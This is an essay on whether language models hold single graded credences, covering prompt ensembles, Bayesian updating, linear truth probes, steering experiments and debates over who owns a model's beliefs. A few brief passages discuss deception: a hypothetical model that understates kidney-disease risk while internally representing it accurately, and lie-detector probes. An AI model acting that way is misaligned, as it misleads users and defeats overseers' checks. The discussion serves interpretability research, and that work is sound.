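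*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) bears more directly on whether a model's answers share one credence. In separate conversations, models often violated extensionality, the rule that equivalent descriptions of an event should receive the same probability. If one wording always lowers the answer by a similar amount, a single credence plus a constant for that wording can account for the difference. Irregular differences would count strongly against a single credence. Stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue, but their earlier answers were then in the context.

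Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising credences in light of new evidence. A person who gives a disease a 20% chance and then learns of a test result three times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones should move to 43%. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models depart from such updates when they take in evidence by different routes. With some routes the updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic often led to better performance on the task, which can easily happen when the exact calculation starts from bad assumptions. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

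A model could still have a single credence before the evidence and another after it. But if the same evidence can lead to different credences by different routes, the credence after the evidence belongs to an instance, not to the model as a whole. Consistency may also improve with capability, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* finds that, among models tested before any fine-tuning, larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the theorem.

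### What successful prediction supports

Smolin and Wilder introduce their work with the interpretationist standard, and by that standard the strongest models have credences about patients, werewolves and survey experiments. The claim is weaker for small models, because framing effects make them hard to interpret as rational. It doesn't yet extend to long tasks, because every decision in the study was a single choice about a yes-or-no question.

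An instrumentalist can accept all the results without drawing that conclusion. She thinks *z* is a good summary because it predicts decisions in new framings, and that in capable models the stated probability is an easily obtained substitute for it. She would also use Pal and colleagues' findings to identify where the summary fails, for instance when a user pushes back.

Realism about a single credence would have been in trouble if no single number had predicted the answers. The predictions succeeded, but realists still have much to establish. Suppose a model had learned to play down kidney disease in every answer while internally representing the true risk accurately. One low *z* could fit all 16 answers very well. A realist would say that this estimate of the model's credence was wrong, whereas an interpretationist might have to accept it, at least until some other behaviour revealed the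 deception. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* concedes that its own tests could not detect a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver.

Smolin and Wilder leave open whether beliefs require a particular kind of internal state, and they warn that a language model may implement beliefs quite differently from a person. They see their work as specifying the behaviour whose internal basis other researchers should look for. For a realist, that basis would have to be a network state that shifts all 16 answers when someone changes it.

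## What a realist must claim about a language model's internals

The realist reading of 0.69, the ensemble credence for the Tagus question, combines several claims about the language model's internals. Evidence for the weaker claims may not settle the stronger ones. For example, researchers might find that a network carries information about which river is longer without finding that its answers depend on that information.

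The "inside" of a language model can mean its weights or its activations. The weights are numbers set by training, and they are the same for every prompt. The activations are numbers that the network computes from the weights and a particular text. For each token, the network computes a list of several thousand numbers and revises it layer by layer, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. It then uses the last token's final list to calculate the probabilities for the next token. Researchers often look for a direction in these lists, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that rises and falls with some property of the text. They can also change the activations partway through a run and see how the output changes.

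### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) recommends looking inside the network because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work poorly on language models. Paying people according to the accuracy of their forecasts gives them a reason to report their real credences, but a language model can't receive the money and might not want it. Researchers can, however, inspect and change every number in the network, and they have no comparable access to a brain.

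Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true, false or somewhere in between, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They propose four standards, each of which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the tag mostly matches the facts on subjects where we would expect the model to know them.
- **Coherence:** the tags roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, and sentences with the same meaning get the same tag.
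- **Uniformity:** researchers can read the tag in the same way whatever the subject.
- **Use:** the tag affects the model's output in the way a belief would.

A realist about ensemble credences starts from a number computed from answers and asks what explains it, so her commitments overlap with these standards but don't match them exactly.

### A graded state that varies with the ensemble credence

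A realist must claim at least that some internal state differs between propositions with high and low ensemble credences. This is almost certainly true, because the network computes the probability of "yes" from its last activations, so these must differ whenever the probability does. A more informative test would use the state of a middle layer during one prompt to predict the average answer to other prompts. If no probe could predict this better than a count of how often each river's name appears in the training text, the realist would have little evidence.

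The state has to match the model's answers, not the facts. The Tagus is longer than the Ebro, so a perfectly accurate truth tag would be close to 1, and 0.69 would be a bad estimate of it. Herrmann and Levinstein do require accuracy, but only on settled questions. They require it because true beliefs would help explain why language models succeed at so many tasks. They also follow the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can't interpret someone as having beliefs unless we take most of them to be true. A realist can use settled questions to find the state and then read it on harder ones, where the model may well be wrong.

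A realist about credence, as opposed to plain belief, must claim that the state itself comes in degrees. Showing that the state varies with the ensemble credence is not enough, because a state that only sorted propositions into true and false would also vary with it. Suppose that with 70 out of 100 prompts the state is "true" and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9, while with the other 30 it is "false" and the probability is 0.2. The mean probability is 0.69, although the state never takes a middle value. If the state's values for uncertain propositions clustered at the two ends, that would count against the realist's claim.

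A probe that outputs 0.69 doesn't settle whether the model itself has a credence of 0.69. If researchers trained the probe to separate true statements from false ones, its output expresses how confidently one can classify a statement as true or false from the model's activations. Similarly, a blurred photograph might leave us 69% sure that a light was on, even though the light itself was either on or off.

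### One state for every prompt

A realist who treats the credence as a common cause must also claim that the same state causes the model's answers across different prompts. Because each prompt about the Tagus has its own context, "the same state" has to mean the same kind of state, formed separately in each run with roughly the same value. In each run, the weights and the two rivers named in the prompt lead to a value, and that value leads to the answer.

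Researchers could test this by training a probe on activations from "Is the Tagus longer than the Ebro?" and similar questions about other rivers, then applying it unchanged to "Would an atlas list the Tagus as longer than the Ebro?" If they had to retrain the probe for every wording, the model might be using different states for different wordings. Coherence similarly requires that rewording a sentence not change its tag. Uniformity requires consistency across subjects as well, so a probe trained on rivers should also work on medicine.

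A failed test would not be conclusive. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model may evaluate "A and B" in a later layer than "A", because it has to evaluate the parts first. A probe that reads only one layer would miss this, but a better method might apply a single rule to both sentences.

They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because we would struggle to find and use a highly irregular representation. For a common-cause realist, uniformity is more than a pragmatic requirement, at least across prompts. If the five prompts relied on five unrelated states, 0.69 would not estimate any single quantity, even if researchers had mapped all five states perfectly.

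### Changing the state and holding it fixed

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, if an internal state causes a model's answers, changing the state should change the answers. In one example, a prompt says that it is raining and offers a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that activation as a belief.

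Beliefs are harder than grammar to test by changing a network's internal states. If researchers change the network's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should be "is" more often and "are" less often. But the effect of changing a belief depends on what else is guiding the output. A model trying to mislead someone would use an accurate belief to choose the wrong answer.

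An intervention can also change the answers simply by making the word "yes" more likely after any question. Researchers can check for this by asking "Is the Tagus shorter than the Ebro?", since a higher credence that the Tagus is longer should make "yes" less likely here.

A common-cause realist is also committed to local independence, which means that once the state is fixed, answers to different prompts should no longer correlate across propositions. Psychologists can hold intelligence fixed only within a statistical model, but researchers could in principle test this directly in a language model by setting the state to the same value for 500 propositions and repeating all the prompts.

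Suppose that the logit for each prompt is the sum of three unrelated quantities: the credence (variance 2), the relative fame of the two rivers (variance 1), and an effect specific to that prompt and proposition (variance 1). The logits for any two prompts then correlate 0.75. With the credence held fixed, they still correlate 0.50, because fame affects both. This second correlation would be zero if the credence were the only common cause, so a value of 0.50 would show that something else also links the answers, though the credence would still be one of their causes.

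In practice, some correlation might remain because the intervention was incomplete. Later layers can use attention to earlier tokens to recover the information that the researchers removed.

### Familiar wording and a confident tone

In a network trained to predict text, a state that meets all these conditions might still represent how likely a form of words is, rather than a credence. For example, the claim that people use only 10% of their brains is false but very familiar. To tell these apart, researchers could put the same claim in unusual words, which should lower a measure of familiarity but leave a credence unchanged. They could also negate a sentence, which should reverse the credence even if both versions are equally common. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a state could also track properties that are harder to distinguish from truth, such as being easy to verify online or believed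 by most Westerners, because these coincide with truth on most statements researchers can use for testing.

A confident tone can be separated from a credence. A model can answer "certainly not" with a credence of 0.05 and "certainly" with a credence of 0.95, and sound equally sure in both cases. A state that controlled tone would be high in both cases and lower when the credence was 0.5. Raising that state would turn "probably not" into "certainly not", while raising the credence far enough would turn "no" into "yes".

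### Stored credences and newly formed ones

The weights exist before anyone asks about the Tagus, but the activations do not. If the weights encode a model's credences, as Keeling and Street assume, they could store which of these two rivers is longer, as they presumably store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. But they might store only the two lengths, which the network compares when the question arrives. A thousand rivers make 499,500 pairs, and it is hard to believe that training stores a separate answer for each. Similarly, most people are certain that the Tagus is longer than a tennis court, although they had never thought about it.

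The realist can therefore accept that the credence forms only when someone asks, provided it forms in the same way each time. Suppose a direct question makes the network compare two stored lengths, while the question about an atlas makes it recall a sentence that calls the Tagus the longest river in the Iberian Peninsula. The answers would agree about the Tagus and the Ebro, and perhaps about many other rivers. But if researchers altered the stored length of the Tagus, only the answer to the direct question would change, which would count against a single credence behind both answers.

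Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires stability over time, though they suggest that it may be reasonable to require some stability within one context. A credence about rivers that changed whenever the conversation turned to cooking would do little to explain the model's answers.

### A worked intervention

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers have found a direction that seems to represent credence. The reading along it is 0.60 for the proposition that one river is longer than another. They change the activations so that the reading becomes 0.80, which raises its logit by 0.98, from 0.41 to 1.39. They then look at four prompts whose slopes they have already estimated.

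If the credence is a common cause, each prompt's logit should shift by 0.98 times its slope, which is 0.98 for a slope of 1 and 0.49 for a slope of 0.5.

For a sampling model, suppose the direction is just one of many features, and the logit for a prompt is the sum of the features that prompt uses. If only prompts A and C use this feature, their logits should both shift by 0.98, and the logits for the other two prompts should not change.

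| Prompt | Slope | Probability of "yes" before | After, with a common cause | After, with a sampling model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Prompt A cannot distinguish the two accounts, and it would not test them at all if the researchers had used it to choose how strongly to shift the activations. The evidence therefore has to come from prompts they did not use to set up the intervention.

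The intervention also has to be narrow, because one that alters many features at once could shift every answer roughly in proportion to its slope, just as new evidence in a prompt can. Researchers would need to make the change smaller and more specific, and check whether the answers still shifted in proportion to their slopes or the change began to affect only some prompts.

An instrumentalist makes no prediction here, because a summary of answers doesn't imply anything about what happens when someone alters an activation. After the experiment, she would calculate a new summary. This doesn't refute her, but if the shifts kept matching the slopes on dozens of new prompts, she would have another regularity that she could record but not explain.

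### Slopes across propositions and within one proposition

The predictions for a common cause assumed that slopes estimated across many propositions also apply when the credence in one proposition changes, but this assumption can be wrong. Borsboom and colleagues make the same point about people. Even if a linear formula describes how height differs between people, it does not follow that any child grows linearly.

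Suppose the answer's logit, for the question about an atlas, has a slope of 1 on the credence's logit across propositions. The model tends to be more confident when the first river is more famous than the second, and this relative fame also directly makes "yes" more likely when the question mentions an atlas. If relative fame rises by 0.8 for each unit of the credence's logit, and each unit of relative fame adds 0.5 to the answer's logit, then fame accounts for 0.4 of the slope and the credence for only 0.6. The intervention changes the credence but not the rivers' fame, so the answer's logit shifts by 0.59 instead of the 0.98 that a slope of 1 would predict.

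A researcher who expected 0.98 might wrongly conclude that there was no common cause. The statistical model could still fit well, because if fame affects only this prompt, the effect can be included in that prompt's slope and error. Smolin and Wilder estimate their slopes from differences between patients, players and experiments, so the slopes don't measure how much an answer would change if the credence about one patient changed.

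Researchers can estimate slopes within a proposition by varying the evidence. They could put 20 statements of different strengths about the two rivers into the context, one at a time, and record how each prompt's answer changes with the credence. Because the rivers' fame in the training text stays the same, these slopes would give a fairer prediction for the intervention, though a statement's wording can also affect an answer.

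If the slopes within every proposition were the same as the slopes across propositions, the credence would be what Borsboom and colleagues call locally homogeneous. If the slopes differed from one proposition to the next, a realist could still defend a common cause for each proposition, but could not use one formula for all of them.

### What a realist can give up

Not every realist has to accept all these commitments. A dispositional realist identifies the credence with a standing tendency to answer, bet and advise in certain ways. A glass is fragile because of its physical structure, even before anyone drops it, but no part of the glass is the fragility. Similarly, a model could have a credence of 0.69 because of how the whole network is arranged, without any single direction or layer containing it. A functionalist can also accept a credence spread over many parts if those parts together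 play the right role.

| Claim | Common-cause realist | Dispositional realist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something internal varies with the ensemble credence | Needs it | Needs it |
| It is graded | Needs a graded state | Needs only a graded tendency |
| The same state is at work for every prompt | Needs it | Can drop it |
| Changing that state changes the answers | Needs it | Can drop it for any single state |
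| The answers are uncorrelated once the state is fixed | Needs it | Can drop it |
| It is distinct from familiar wording and a confident tone | Needs it | Needs it |
| It exists before the question | Can drop it if the state forms the same way each time | Gets it for free, since the tendency exists already |

Unlike an instrumentalist, the dispositional realist holds that the tendency exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that some arrangement of the network produces it. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for something like this when they say that a model that tracked truth in an elaborate, piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation.

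A common cause would explain why answers to differently worded questions agree, and would let researchers predict what happens when they change it. Dispositional realism, the weaker position, explains much less, since it attributes a "yes" answer to the model's tendency to answer "yes" to such questions. Thomson's overlapping elements could produce a stable tendency of this kind, so dispositional realism is compatible with a sampling model, and evidence for the tendency is not evidence against that model.

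### Whose credence it is

A realist also has to say whether the credence belongs to the weights, to each of the five instances or to something else. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several possible owners of a language model's mental states.

The simplest candidate for the owner of the beliefs is the model, meaning its architecture and weights. Chalmers rejects this candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs". Beckmann and Butlin report three of his objections to the model: it is an abstract object, it doesn't change as a conversation proceeds, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation can move between servers and one server can handle many conversations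 at once.

If credences belong to conversations, the five prompts go to five different believers, and 0.69 is more like the result of a small opinion poll than one individual's degree of belief. To measure a single instance's credence, researchers would have to copy its context and ask each copy a different question, as Smolin and Wilder did with copies that shared a piece of reasoning. The five copies in the Tagus example share only an empty context, so whether their average is anyone's credence depends on whether a model can have one before it has read anything.

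Beckmann and Butlin take the believer to be the instance rather than the thread. The two views differ when a service switches models during a conversation. The new model can't use its predecessor's activations, so it computes its own from the transcript. Its credence about the Tagus might be 0.40 where the old model's was 0.69, even without new evidence. On Chalmers's view, one entity would have changed its mind for no reason, whereas on Beckmann and Butlin's, one believer would have replaced another.

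Beckmann and Butlin also propose two candidates based on personas, which are stable characters with fairly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that most chatbots present. The owner of the beliefs might be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. Or it might be the machinery in the running model that produces that persona, in which case every conversation with the assistant involves the same believer. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose among these two views and the instance view.

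Attributing the credence to this shared machinery suits a prompt ensemble best, because answers from five contexts can then be evidence about the same credence. But the prompts must all keep the model in the same persona. According to work by Lampinen and colleagues that Beckmann and Butlin cite, the direction that represents whether a claim is true depends on the persona. A model might then have a credence of 0.69 as the assistant and a quite different one as another character, even though its weights are the same.

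Ordinary role-play seems to matter less. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallower roles, and cite evidence that playing a historical figure leaves a model's representations of truth largely intact. If so, a model told to answer as a medieval astronomer might say that the sun goes round the earth while its credence in that claim stays the same.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin measured the activations of Qwen 3 32B along a direction that tracks how assistant-like they are, during a conversation in which the model gradually came to describe itself as conscious. While the model was processing the user's words, the measurements were almost the same whether or not the researchers had forced its replies to stay assistant-like. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses this direction to represent the user during the user's turns. If truth directions behave similarly,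 a probe applied to the words of a question might detect what the user seems to believe.

### Credences in written reasoning

The credence may also lie in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, since that text can be a common cause of its later answers. The text is part of the instance but not of the weights or activations. A realist could therefore accept a written estimate as the carrier of the credence if they attribute credences to instances, but not if they expect to find the credence in the network.

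The text affects an answer only through the activations that the network computes from it, so the text and the activations are not rival causes. The important question is whether the activations contain anything that a reader could not learn from the text. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of Claude, Anthropic's language model, having to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it" and producing a line ending in "rabbit". A feature representing "rabbit" was active before the model had written the first word of the new line, so nobody could have found "rabbit" in the text at that point. A credence could likewise be present in the activations before any sentence states it, or even if no sentence ever does.

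The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the steps at which a model produces successive tokens are too weakly connected for any believer to persist through them, since they share only the transcript and the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more than the transcript does. They calculate that predicting the next token at position 101 in Llama 3 70B involves 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. But they also explain that when a conversation moves to a new server, the server usually recomputes the activations from the transcript, with almost identical results. For a given model, then, the transcript and the weights together determine nearly everything that attention carries. Birch is right about what the steps share, but the weights can recover much more from the transcript than is apparent from its text alone.

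Researchers can change a model's stored activations without changing the text of the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin did this with a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They altered the activations stored for its earlier replies and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "language model" every time, whereas without the change it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They describe the result as preliminary, and it concerns the model's persona, not its credences.

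The same method could test where a credence is located. Researchers could keep a written estimate of 70% in the context, lower the supposed credence in the stored activations, and ask the model to decide whether to bet on the Tagus. They could then restore the activations and change the written estimate to 30%. If the bets changed with the written estimate but not with the activations, the written estimate would be a better candidate for the common cause than the internal state the researchers had found.

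## What probes and interventions have found inside language models

No published study appears to have changed one candidate credence state in a language model and then measured the model's answers to a whole prompt ensemble. Researchers have done parts of that experiment, usually with one or two prompts, and the results support some of the realist's claims much more than others.

Some researchers look for a state that is high for true statements and low for false ones, while others look for the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives. If *c* is the model's credence that the Tagus is longer than the Ebro, its confidence in its answer should be the larger of *c* and 1 − *c*, so a confidence of 0.95 fits both a firm "yes" and a firm "no". A realist about credence needs a state of the first kind, but the best recent interventions have targeted the second.

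### How researchers train a probe

To train a probe for truth, researchers run the model on statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations at one layer for the last token. A linear probe gives each of these numbers a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations minus their average over the training statements, and *w* is the list of weights. Training adjusts the weights until true statements mostly get a high probability and false ones a low one. The trained weights define a "truth direction" in the activations.

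A probe's success on its training statements is very little evidence that it can tell true statements from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". For each statement, they had 4,096 activations from their main model, Llama 3.1 8B. With more activations than statements, some set of weights can separate almost any division of the statements into two groups, even a random one. They therefore tested each probe on 478 other statements. They scored the probes with the concordance index, which here is the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the probe rates the true one higher.

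Even if a probe classifies new statements perfectly, this shows only that the network's activations carry information about whether the statements are true. A network might associate Paris with France because this helps it predict the next word. A probe could use that association to classify sentences accurately as true or false, even if the network never used it to determine whether a sentence was true.

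Early work on truth probes was partly a search for lie detectors. In 2022 Burns and colleagues found truth directions without telling the probe which statements were true, relying instead on the constraint that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled statements, and Marks and Tegmark reported that linear probes worked across topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the statements.

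Poulis and colleagues found that this failure depends on the layer probed. From the fourth of Llama's 32 layers onwards, a probe trained on positive statements about cities separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its concordance in layers 4 to 10 was close to zero, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would fail in the same way. By the middle layers, the probe handled negation well. Llama seems to compute something closer to truth, but in later layers than the scores on positive statements suggest.

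### A state that varies with confidence

A realist must claim at least that some internal state varies with the model's answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this for confidence. They put 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four options, to Gemma 3 27B and measured its confidence in two ways. The first measure was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For the second, they showed the model its answer in a separate prompt and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

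They then trained probes on the activations at the last token before the answer. The probes explained 58% of the variation in the first measure and 39% in the second. As a control, they trained probes on activations from the end of the question, before the model had read the options. These explained almost nothing, so the topic and wording of the question can't account for the result.

The 39% figure is more interesting to a realist because the activations came from one prompt and the stated confidence from another. A state that forms while the model answers a question therefore carries information about the model's stated confidence in a different context. This supports the claim for two prompts, but it is untested whether such a state would also predict the average answer to dozens of differently worded prompts.

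The control also bears on when the state forms. Confidence in an answer can hardly exist before there are options to choose from, so the result doesn't show whether the weights already store a credence about the rivers. This matters little to a common-cause realist, who can accept a credence that forms on demand.

### Graded or close to binary

If confidence is normally distributed, a variable that records only whether it is above or below average can explain up to 64% of its variation, so explaining 58% doesn't require a graded state.

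Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a state in Gemma 4 31B that looks nearly binary. The model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and Kumaran recorded its activations just after each answer. Later the model was shown its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". A probe on the earlier activations predicted this choice with a concordance of 0.94, even though the model had not yet been told that it could decline. The best probe on activations from the end of the question, before the model answered, reached only 0.68.

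The readings formed two well-separated clusters. The smaller one held 15.7% of the answers, and the model went on to withhold 15.3%.

This is evidence against a smooth scale, but it doesn't refute a graded credence. The choice between answering and declining is binary, so a model could compare a graded credence with a threshold and store the result. The probe would find that stored result, because Kumaran trained it to find whatever best separates the two choices. To find out whether the model also has a graded credence, researchers would have to train a probe on something graded, such as the average answer to many prompts, and see whether its readings fill the middle of the scale.

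Stated confidence percentages don't help here. Gemma 4 gave its confidence as 100% on more than 98% of a set of science questions.

The states in these experiments also predict rather poorly whether an answer is correct. When Kumaran trained a probe on the same activations to predict correctness, it reached about 0.66. This is compatible with realism, since a credence can be wrong, but the state should not be read as a well-calibrated probability of being right.

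### The same direction for different prompts

A credence can be a common cause only if the same state operates however a statement is worded. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" They measured the cosine between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For simple facts about cities, the cosine fell almost to zero.

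However, probes trained under differently worded instructions pointed in nearly the same direction. One instruction asked whether the statement was true or false, and another asked whether the model could evaluate its truthfulness. Prompts with instructions ended in a colon and bare statements in a full stop, but when Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a full stop, the results in the relevant layers were consistent with the originals.

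This is encouraging for a realist about ensemble credences. The five Tagus prompts are all phrased as questions, so they resemble the instructed prompts more than the bare statements. The low cosine between the two formats' probe directions may also exaggerate the difference between the formats, because many different directions can separate the same statements. Training a probe on one format and applying it to the other is a fairer test. For simple city facts and their negations, the probe's performance dropped sharply only in certain layers.

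Probes transferred less well when the task changed. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The longer lists therefore had their own readable truth direction, which the first probe did not capture. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

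Probes transferred much better between simple tasks. A probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on the city statements when the model read them without an instruction, and 1.00 with one. Arithmetic and geography surprisingly share a direction, which is some of the best evidence for a general representation of truth. Comparing two river lengths falls somewhere between recalling one fact and counting through a list, so it isn't obvious which result applies to it.

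The claim of a single state holds up fairly well for simple facts and across different instructions, but fails for tasks with several steps. These results all concern whether statements are in fact true. Poulis and colleagues did not study the models' answers, so their probes might disagree with what the models would say. They also used fairly small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### One state that many computations use

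For something to be a common cause of a model's different answers, the computations that produce those answers must all use it. It is not enough for it to appear in the same place for every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested for this shared use with ordinary concepts in Anthropic's Claude models.

Researchers found a direction in a language model's activations for each word in its vocabulary. Adding a little of that direction to the activations makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce the word at that point or later. The researchers could then swap two concepts by measuring how much of each direction was present and exchanging the amounts. When they replaced "France" with "China" this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed sentences about France with China's capital, language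 and continent.

They repeated this with 16 kinds of sentence about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 trials when they doubled the swap's strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present, and the swap worked much better for countries than for numbers.

These results show that many different computations in a language model can use the same state. That removes one possible objection to realism about credence, that neural networks don't work this way. It doesn't show that credences work this way, since representing a country is very different from representing a degree of belief.

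Another of their experiments fits a realist reading less well. They gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

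The network must therefore have carried information about the language in more than one form. It used the form that Gurnee and colleagues had changed when reporting and reasoning, and another when continuing the text. If credences work the same way, a stated probability and a carefully considered bet might depend on one state, while the next-token probability of "yes" depended on another. An ensemble that mixed the two kinds of answer would then average two different quantities.

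### Changing confidence and watching a decision

Kumaran and colleagues tried to change confidence directly. They added a fifth option, declining to answer, to the four-option questions. They then selected 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B strongly preferred its best answer to declining, and 25 on which that preference was weak or absent. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a confidence direction. Adding such a direction to the activations while the model runs is called steering.

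They steered the model on 500 other questions. Without steering, it declined to answer 28.2% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Steering equally strongly in a random direction would have been a stricter control than no steering, but disruption alone is unlikely to explain such large effects in opposite directions.

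A more serious doubt is whether the direction represents confidence or just reluctance to answer. Kumaran and colleagues selected the questions partly by the probability of declining, so adding the direction might simply make declining less likely. In their statistical analysis, a shift of probability from declining to the real answers accounts for 67% of the effect. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so a large enough shift is the decision to answer and can hardly be an independent explanation of that decision.

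Kumaran's later experiment avoids some of this difficulty, because the directions came from activations recorded before Gemma 4 was told that it could decline. One direction was the difference between activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and those for the 100 with the lowest. The other was computed the same way, but with answers ranked by the probability of the chosen option. The cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.35 and 0.48 in the layers that mattered most. Kumaran removed the part that each direction shared with the other and used what was left to steer the later decision.

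In a test on 200 questions, steering with either remainder changed how often the model declined to answer, compared with no steering. Pushing the stated-confidence remainder downwards made the model decline more often, while pushing it upwards had a smaller effect, probably because the model rarely declined without steering.

These two studies are good evidence that a confidence-related state affects at least one decision. A realist also needs the same intervention to change stated probabilities, yes-or-no answers and bets in the right proportions. A promising earlier finding is that activations just after the answer influence the confidence a model states. But activations at that position can vary in many directions, and the direction that affects stated confidence may not be the one that affects decisions.

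### Predicting a shift without causing it

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) most clearly shows the difference between decoding a state and finding a cause. It studies confidence that shifts for no good reason. One of its physics problems gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the laboratory's floor area and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to this answer was almost two thirds lower with the larger floor.

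Mishra and colleagues wrote 155 sets of four problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to verify that the detail could not affect the answer. They counted a model as sensitive to a set if the probability of the correct answer fell by at least 39%. Qwen was sensitive to half of the 140 sets they used to study it, and Llama 3.1 8B was sensitive to 23% of them.

Before Qwen wrote anything, a probe on its activations predicted which sets these would be, with a concordance of 0.76. A classifier that used only the words of the problem reached 0.65, but one based on how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens reached 0.73. With only 135 sets, the difference between 0.76 and 0.73 could easily be due to chance.

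If the probe's direction caused sensitivity, adding it should make the model respond to details it would otherwise ignore. Sensitivity rose steadily, but even at twice the probe's usual scale, only 37% of the previously stable sets crossed the threshold.

Mishra and colleagues then switched off some of Qwen's attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. They used 20 sets to which Qwen was strongly sensitive.

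| Change to the network | Share of the confidence drop removed |
| --- | --- |
| Switch off four heads in layer 16 | 187% |
| Switch off only the most important of the four | 185% |
| Make the same kind of change in another layer | 37% |
| Make random changes of the same size | 2% |

Figures above 100% mean the intervention overshot, making the model more confident with the distracting detail than with the original one. The model's accuracy on 40 other problems hardly changed, so the intervention probably did not damage its general performance. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama or in a larger reasoning model.

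The successful intervention therefore acted on a component the probe had not identified, and the direction the probe had identified only partly produced the effect. Someone who found a direction that predicted ensemble credences with a concordance of 0.76 would be in the same position as Mishra and colleagues before their interventions.

### Holding the state fixed

Nobody seems to have tested whether answers to different prompts stop correlating once the credence is held fixed, as a common-cause realist predicts.

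Gurnee and colleagues similarly changed a single concept inside a model. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to represent a spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal representation changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, they built a fuller representation of the unnamed concept and split it into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. Swapping only the remainder gave the expected new answer 28% of the time. When they also held the word directions for the original concept at their original values, the rate fell to 6%.

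The remainder thus seems to have influenced the answer mainly by changing the word directions. Once a common cause is fixed, changes elsewhere should make little difference, as happened here. A test for credence would have to show the same pattern across many prompts and propositions at once.

### Familiar words and willingness to commit

Negation provides a partial test of whether a truth direction only measures how familiar the wording is, since a sentence like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true but rarely written. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained passed this test in the middle and later layers but failed it in the early ones. This is some evidence that, for simple facts, the models have an internal state distinct from the familiarity of the wording.

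The probability of an answer is harder to separate from the words around it. In the physics problems, the probability of the correct answer fell most when the irrelevant number was close to it. When one problem also mentioned an unrelated torque of 6.9, the probability of the correct answer, 6.928 newton metres, fell by a factor of more than 20,000. The model may just have become more likely to write "6.9", which would be little evidence about its beliefs concerning the physics, but anyone who treated the probability of the exact answer as a credence would have recorded a large drop in belief.

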